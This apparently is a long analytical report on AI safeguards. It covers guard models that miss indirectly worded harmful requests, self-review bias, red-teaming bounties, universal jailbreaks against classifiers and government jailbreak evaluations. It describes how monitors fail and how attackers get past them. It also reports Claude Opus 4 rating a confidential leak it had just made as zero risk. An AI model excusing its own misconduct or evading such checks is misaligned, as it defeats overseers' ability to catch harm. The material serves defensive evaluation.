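Fable 5 launched with another response to a flag, which the announcement didn't mention. If a request seemed aimed at building a frontier language model, the system would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

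Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Understanding AI reports that some worried academics could no longer test the model or use it for public-interest research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". The objection to secrecy holds even if very few answers are flagged, because anyone working near the restricted subject has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

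Not telling users that an answer was flagged may improve security. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that automated jailbreak methods have little to learn from when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. But harmless users also can't tell when the classifier has flagged them by mistake, so they don't report it, and the company has less evidence for correcting the classifier.

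The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would also go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. It called its choice of hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. According to a reader's comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the visible version had a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce.

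Reviewing conversations later, as Anthropic does with self-assessment, also hides the flag from attackers, and harmless users still get the model's normal answer.

### Traffic that never reaches the check

All of these calculations assume that the check runs on the traffic. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the company's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

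The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

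That is somewhat reassuring, but the search could find only what Sonnet 5 identified. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist, and it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web also reports a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers.

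Self-review would not necessarily have avoided the first gap. A setting could just as easily skip the instruction that starts Anthropic's self-assessment, and a full critique-and-revise loop or an activation probe also depends on software around the model. Only safety training stays with the model wherever it is used. Self-review does remove one possible point of failure, since it doesn't require connecting a second model.

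A company can make gaps less likely by placing the check in the software that runs the model, so that every product and internal tool passes through it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls of this type that are still being built and are meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. If some staff need an exemption from blocking, the system should still log their traffic.

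Operators should also send known harmful test prompts along every route and count the flags. A route with no flags at all is suspect. At a 0.05% flag rate, 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, would have produced about 200 flags daily. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary traffic, so the true number could have been much higher or lower. But even at a hundredth of that rate, a week without any flags would have been a strong sign that the classifiers were off.

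## Testing whether the model and its checker miss the same things

A check that catches 90% of the harmful items in a benchmark may catch far fewer of the harmful answers the generator writes. Safety training already makes the generator refuse the requests that are easiest to recognise as harmful. If the check relies on the same signs of harm, it will mostly flag requests the generator would have refused anyway and miss the harmful ones that the generator answers. A builder can measure this overlap, known as correlated failure, by counting how often the generator and the check both fail on the same item.

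### How often two checks both miss

Suppose two checks judge the same harmful items. One misses a share *m*<sub>1</sub> of them and the other a share *m*<sub>2</sub>. The share that both miss is

both miss = *m*<sub>1</sub> · *m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ · √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) · *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If the checks fail independently, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If each check misses 10%, the square root is 0.09. Together they then miss 1% at ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1.

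*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to safeguards for language models and points out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second check but does not remove it. At ρ = 0.5, the second check in the example catches 45% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% for an independent check.

The formula holds only when both checks judge the same input, so it doesn't apply when one stage rewrites the text that the next one receives. The value of ρ can also mislead, because it can't reach 1 if the miss rates differ. For checks that miss 5% and 20%, the highest possible ρ is 0.46. At that value, the weaker check adds nothing because it misses everything the stronger one misses, even though 0.46 looks like a moderate correlation.

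Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted how often two safeguards both missed the same action, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses (ρ) was about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

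The rules missed 53% of cases about cloud accounts and software pipelines, which they weren't written for. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but couldn't establish that they were independent. No attacker was adapting to either the rules or the judges.

### When the generator judges its own work

In self-review, the generator and the checker share the same weights, so a high correlation between their misses would not be surprising. But the format of the review also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge actions in three formats. In the neutral format, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model acted and rated the action in a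 single response.

For code, the researchers used real software bugs with tests that show whether a proposed fix, or patch, works. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, it rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 8 of 100 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier turn (AUROC 0.92) and about 11 of 100 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response (AUROC 0.89). Most of the change came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

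The researchers also planted instructions to write something insecure in the code comments, and kept only the patches that followed them. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that it had written the patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

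Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, not on who the prompt said had written it. In the neutral format, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten among prompts that attributed the patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody.

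The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who tests a self-review prompt on another model's stored answers could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use.

These were short tasks, mostly about code and agent actions, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The effect could be quite different in size for chat answers to harmful questions, but it is still a good reason to test the exact format the live system will use.

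The biased format also saves operators compute, because it can reuse the KV cache, but Khullar and colleagues warn that using it probably weakens monitoring. Anthropic's self-assessment uses this format, though Anthropic trained Claude specifically for that task, which may reduce the bias.

One compromise is to review each conversation within its own context and repeat the review in a fresh context for a random sample. If conversations are about 10,000 tokens long, repeating the review for one in fifty would add about 200 tokens per conversation on average. If the fresh reviews flag many conversations that the first reviews passed, the operator knows that saving tokens this way lets problems through.

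A fresh context removes only the bias that comes from the format. If the generator lacks the information needed to identify a dangerous step in a chemical procedure, it will miss the danger in a new conversation too.

### Whether models favour their own writing

Self-attribution bias is a change in how a model judges the same text when that text is presented as its own. Researchers have more often studied self-preference, in which a judge scores its own outputs higher than other models' outputs. Self-preference is harder to interpret because a strong model's outputs may deserve the higher scores.

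Some evidence suggests that models favour text they recognise as their own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63 in cases where the preference was harmful. The more capable judge was more accurate overall but still showed the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the preference was stronger when the judge recognised its own output. Familiar wording did not fully explain the preference.

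*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

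When the prompt described a selection as the judge's own, the average rating was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when it named another language model as the source, regardless of the actual source. This seems to conflict with the finding of Khullar and colleagues that stating authorship has little effect. The tasks may explain the difference, since a set of story elements has no correct rating and a label can therefore influence the judge more than it can for a patch that contains a security flaw. A builder can leave authorship out of a review prompt before researchers settle the question, because doing so has no drawback.

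### What guard models miss when the generator answers

A separate classifier avoids the generator's bias towards its own work, but it can still fail on the same requests as the generator. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, keeping the aim of each request the same. AI judges checked every version, and people checked a sample.

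Karne sent each version to the generator, Gemma-4-31B-IT, eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then ran four guard models on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary user prompts. As the wording became less explicit, all four flagged fewer requests and the generator answered more.

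The table shows recall on the indirect requests. The last column gives the ρ these figures imply between the generator's failures to refuse and the guard's misses.

| Guard model | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

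The overlap is larger when the test includes all three wordings, because wording made a request hard for both models. Of the 1,941 versions, Gemma answered 22% and Qwen3Guard missed 24%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 5% of the versions, but both failed on about 14%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5.

Much of this is missing from the usual scores. Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.85 on the indirect requests and at least 0.99 on the others, and it flagged 99% of the blunt ones. A vendor that tested it on blunt requests could truthfully report near-perfect recall, but nearly all of those flags would be on requests that Gemma refuses anyway.

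Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered less explicit versions of them. The best guard missed 153 of these and the worst missed 321. Even with thresholds loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, which is far too many for a check that blocks requests, the guards still missed more than a third on average.

Karne found that in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard, the activations that normally indicate harm weakened as the wording became less explicit. Karne then computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect and blunt requests, and added it to the activations for indirect requests without changing their text. With this change, the guard flagged all of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the rate to 96%, so the guard apparently treated bluntness itself as a sign of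 harm.

Retraining helped a great deal. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and measured recall on held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers, where the original guard scored 0.24:

- Training on the requests in their original wording raised recall to 0.42.
- Training on all three wordings raised it to 0.98, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data had been harmful.
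- Adding harmless requests in all three wordings brought those false alarms down to 1.1%, with recall at 0.89.

However, the last version flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% for the original guard. Adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones barely reduced this rate and cancelled the retrained guard's improvement on other benchmarks. Adding harmless examples that contained alarming words, written in all three wordings, worked better. Together with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, these examples cut the rate to 4.8% and kept recall at 0.88. Builders should therefore include both harmful and harmless examples in any style of wording that real users adopt.

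The main limit of the study is that the text guards read only the prompts. At least one of Gemma's answers was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, according to two automated graders, so an exchange classifier, which also reads the answer, might catch many of these harmful answers. The results are strong evidence against relying on an input check, but they don't show how large the gap is for an exchange classifier. The study also used only single-turn requests in English, though the pattern did recur with a second generator, Qwen3-32B.

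Karne did not test self-review. The closest test used a monitor that scores each request using the generator's internal representation of harm. Its recall was 0.24 on the indirect requests that the generator answered. A generator that reviews only the request would probably have a similar weakness, but one that reviews its finished answer has more information.

### Whether a different company's model helps

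Studies of general questions suggest that buying the checker from another company prevents fewer shared failures than an operator might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

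A model that marks another's work accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. As a result, the judges in that study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for each model's accuracy. Its comparison of 130 models also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

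Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and neither tested guard models. A classifier trained on a detailed set of rules might make different mistakes from the general-purpose model it started from. The results matter most for harms that take expert knowledge to recognise, because many models may share the same gaps in that knowledge.

Newer models show the same pattern on tasks closer to safety checks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges choosing the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general test set and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set built for safety training. On the general set, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges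 from different companies as among three Gemini models.

For a panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, a common estimate of how many independent judges it is worth is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

Three judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. The equivalent number of judges describes how much separate evidence the panel provides and doesn't predict its accuracy.

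Weaker models can add some independence to a panel of judges. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general set, but the small models were wrong much more often. A majority vote of six frontier and five open-weight judges was right on 91.5% of the general set, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the safety set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

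A different brand name is weak evidence that a guard model makes different mistakes from the generator. A company that fine-tunes its guard from the same model family as its generator has a particular reason to measure how much their mistakes overlap, but a company that buys its guard elsewhere also has reason to measure this.

### Combining different kinds of check

Checks that work in different ways may overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their activation probe and two text classifiers scored the stored exchanges from human attacks. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two checks order the exchanges from least to most suspicious, was lower between the probe and the text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 than between the two text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This helps explain why the probe and a text classifier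 worked so well together in Anthropic's tests.

The comparison has two limits. Anthropic had fine-tuned both text classifiers on similar examples, so they may have been unusually alike, and another company's classifier might differ from them as much as the probe did. The rank correlation also covers every score, so it doesn't directly measure joint misses, which are harmful exchanges that score below both thresholds.

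Karne's results are less encouraging. Besides the four text guards, the study included three monitors that read Gemma's activations, making 21 pairs. At a shared 1% false-positive rate, both monitors in a pair missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would have in 15 of the 21 pairs. The excess was small, at most 23 of the 344 requests. It averaged about 10 requests for two text guards, 15 for two activation monitors and 7 for one of each. This is consistent with the idea that mixing types reduces the overlap, but the differences are too small to prove much.

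The monitors' individual weakness was a larger problem than the overlap in what they missed. The best pair missed 163 of the 344, and would have missed 149 even if the two monitors' misses had been independent. Adding more checks of similar quality won't help much when they are all weak on the same type of request. Anthropic's probe and classifier checked the answers as well as the prompts and were much stronger individually, which probably explains why combining them worked so much better.

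A pair of monitors can be compared fairly with a single monitor only at the same false-positive rate. When each monitor kept its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the pair's apparent benefit came from flagging more prompts overall. At a 1% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153, and no pair missed fewer when a flag from either monitor was enough. Averaging the rankings of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard reduced the misses to 133. Averaging can work better than an either-or rule because two moderately high scores can together trigger a flag when neither would alone.

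Two checks can miss the same items without sharing a flaw, because some items are hard for any check. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among the judges, depending on the estimation method. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise found that difficulty explained much of the overlap in their tests. If two checks share a flaw, replacing one may help, but if the items are hard for every available check, the builder needs better training data or a check that sees more of the exchange.

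### A test procedure

The following test needs the generator, the check and a few hundred harmful requests. The figures in it are invented.

1. Write each harmful request in several styles, from blunt to indirect, and prepare harmless requests in the same styles. A well-trained generator refuses nearly everything blunt. Gemma answered only 12 of Karne's 647 blunt requests, which is too few to measure recall on.

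2. Run the generator as it will run in production, several times per request, and keep the answers that give harmful help. People should read a random sample, including some answers that an AI grader has marked as harmless. A grader related to the checker may share its blind spots, and those misses would then disappear from the results. In Karne's study, most disagreements between people and the AI judge were over answers that people counted as help and the judge did not.

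3. Set the threshold on harmless traffic before looking at recall. If the pipeline has more than one check, set the thresholds so that the whole pipeline stays within the false-positive limit.

4. Run the check on the answers that the generator has just written. For self-review, use the same conversation format as the live system, then repeat the review in a fresh context. A large gap between the two is a sign of self-attribution bias. Stored answers from another model can't replace this step.

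5. Report recall separately for the requests that the generator answers. Suppose a check on prompts gives these results for 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Check flags | Check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator refuses | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Generator answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The check's recall is 90% overall but 70% on the requests the generator answers, which are the ones that matter. The generator and the check both fail on 6% of requests, three times the 2% expected if their failures were independent, and the formula gives a ρ of 0.33. Refusals contain nothing harmful, so only the row of answered requests counts for a check that reads answers.

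6. Judge a new check by how many harmful answers it catches that the existing ones miss. In Yang's tests, an extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that got past any combination of three judges. Its accuracy on its own would have made it look like an improvement.

7. Give a range with every result. If two checks have no joint misses on 300 harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Yang's seven joint misses in 560 cases are consistent with anything from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

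8. Repeat the test whenever the generator or the check changes, and record which model version produced each verdict. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only trace was the version recorded with each call.

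## Testing each design against jailbreaks

Real attackers reword a blocked request until something works, which a fixed set of test prompts can't reproduce. Companies therefore use red-teaming, inviting people to attack a system and counting how many attempts succeed. Anthropic has published results from several rounds of red-teaming on its classifiers, with well over 1.5 million attempts. The self-review experiments described earlier used only a few hundred prompts each, so there is much less evidence on self-review than on classifiers.

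### How a red-teaming test works

Anthropic looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions, because it expects a dangerous user to ask many. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumes that someone with only basic scientific training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a chemical or biological weapon. A universal jailbreak would help that person far more than a trick that works on one question, and anyone could copy it once it appeared online. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help.

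A typical round works like this:

1. The company gives testers a fixed list of harmful questions, usually eight or ten, and asks for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them.
2. A model without safeguards answers the same questions. A language model turns the details that recur in those answers, such as a temperature or a type of protocol, into a grading rubric for each question.
3. The testers attack the guarded model, and a language model grades the answers they obtain. In Anthropic's newer rounds, an answer passes if it scores at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer.
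4. The company pays according to how many questions the strategy gets past. The top bounty in those rounds was $25,000 to $35,000.
5. The company counts hours and attempts, because finding nothing means more after 3,000 hours than after 30.

Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions, and they report separately whether it passes on all eight. A system can therefore have several high-risk vulnerabilities even if its developer reports that nobody found a jailbreak that passes on all eight.

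An answer that passes a jailbreak test may still be worse than one from a model without safeguards. In a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, the average scores of passing answers to the eight questions totaled about 39 rubric points, compared with 56 for a model without safeguards. Part of the gap probably arose because testers moved on as soon as they passed a question, but the disguises that hide a request from a classifier can also confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who found a disguise that confused the model less would get better answers.

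### The first classifiers

In the first large test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic gave them ten questions and offered up to $15,000, and that nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute for a public service, so the result doesn't show how well a practical version would resist jailbreaks.

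A more practical version stopped over 95% of the 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks described earlier. Anthropic designed some of those attacks to get around classifiers, but none changed in response to a block.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on over 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal. According to its safeguards report, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

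The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. For the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker has more than a week. Anthropic also cautions that the classifiers it later put into production were smaller and had a stricter limit on false positives.

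The grader also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Anyone who uses a language model as a grader should count its refusals separately, because a refusal to grade can look like a successful defence.

After someone reports a jailbreak, a company can generate variations on it and retrain the classifier. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It trained on variations of the first half, and attack success on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could take days. False positives on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even with such fast repairs, Anthropic expected that a highly effective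 public jailbreak might be available on as many as 10% to 20% of days.

### Whether the newer classifiers are harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues compare four later systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities testers found per thousand attempts. The last column adds 95% intervals, calculated assuming that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Classifier system | Model it guarded | Finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
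|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production cascade, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

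The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single find, and its uncertainty interval includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a difference this large in the production system's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The evidence for the newer designs as a group is somewhat stronger. All three read the answer together with its prompt, and together they had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in their favour would occur about one time in 22.

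That calculation doesn't account for differences between the rounds. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and moved more of the reward to attacks that worked on many questions. The practice and the new reward structure should have made the testers more effective, but the new questions may have been harder. The guarded models also differed, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

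The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, averaging 114 attempts an hour, so they probably automated many of them. A tester who sends a thousand near-copies of a failed prompt lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt without showing that the system is any stronger.

Discovery times also don't show which system is strongest. The only discovery against the production system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note is longer than any other system lasted before its first. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. Testers found four attacks on the oldest system that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, and one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No tester in the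 bounty programme found one against either of the two cascades.

Outside the programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty round with no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that one was hard for the participants to find.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

A much narrower jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the market in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Within days of the launch on June 9, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past them. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

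On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company disputed the decision. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

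Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had given the researchers nothing new. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. This is a good argument about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, since the researchers may not have tried it on harder targets. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set the model apart.

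The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes the extra false alarms on ordinary coding described earlier. This figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who starts from a different one. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

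The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
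- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total score determines the level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores are too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

The baseline rises as other tools improve, so a jailbreak's score can fall. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests captured everything the Amazon technique could do, that technique would presumably be CJS-0 too. Scores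 will depend on who chooses the comparison models and how thoroughly they explore the technique, and a company that scores a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low result.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. A shared definition would make published results easier to compare.

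### Tests by governments and other outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but jailbreaking is getting harder, at least for some kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the institute's Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and 7 hours for the second.

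The protection can be much stronger against some harms than others. Davies reported that, on a single model, the institute's testers needed about 5 hours to get help with the biological misuse the developer had focused on, but around 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, which suggests that the improvement came from deliberate work on safeguards. A buyer should therefore ask which harms a vendor's red-teaming covered.

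More recent results on cybersecurity are less reassuring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it then strengthened the safeguards for GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers that read the model's activations and by covering more of the universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found.

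UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some of them within hours. Penligent, a security vendor, says in its blog summary of OpenAI's system card that the jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. Defenders therefore cannot count on the loss of quality that Anthropic measured. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

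Government testers can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of the usual guardrails, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses, though an attack could spread quickly once someone published it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

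An independent comparison by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, gives a better idea of what a less skilled attacker could do. The group ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one.

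| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber, $58 for a jailbreak that works in every domain tested |

FAR.AI found nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. These results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the attacks that UK AISI reported, and FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, some from public forums, without an expert to refine them. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks. When it brought in expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold.

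These tests measure whole systems, which combine refusal training, classifiers and other monitoring. They show that layered safeguards can make a large difference, but not how much of that difference comes from the classifiers.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Companies that can't train their own classifier often use a published guard model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were new, and many of the new ones presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work.

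Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The other guards also did worse on the new prompts. Young suggests that the guards may have learned the style of the public collections or even been trained on the same prompts.

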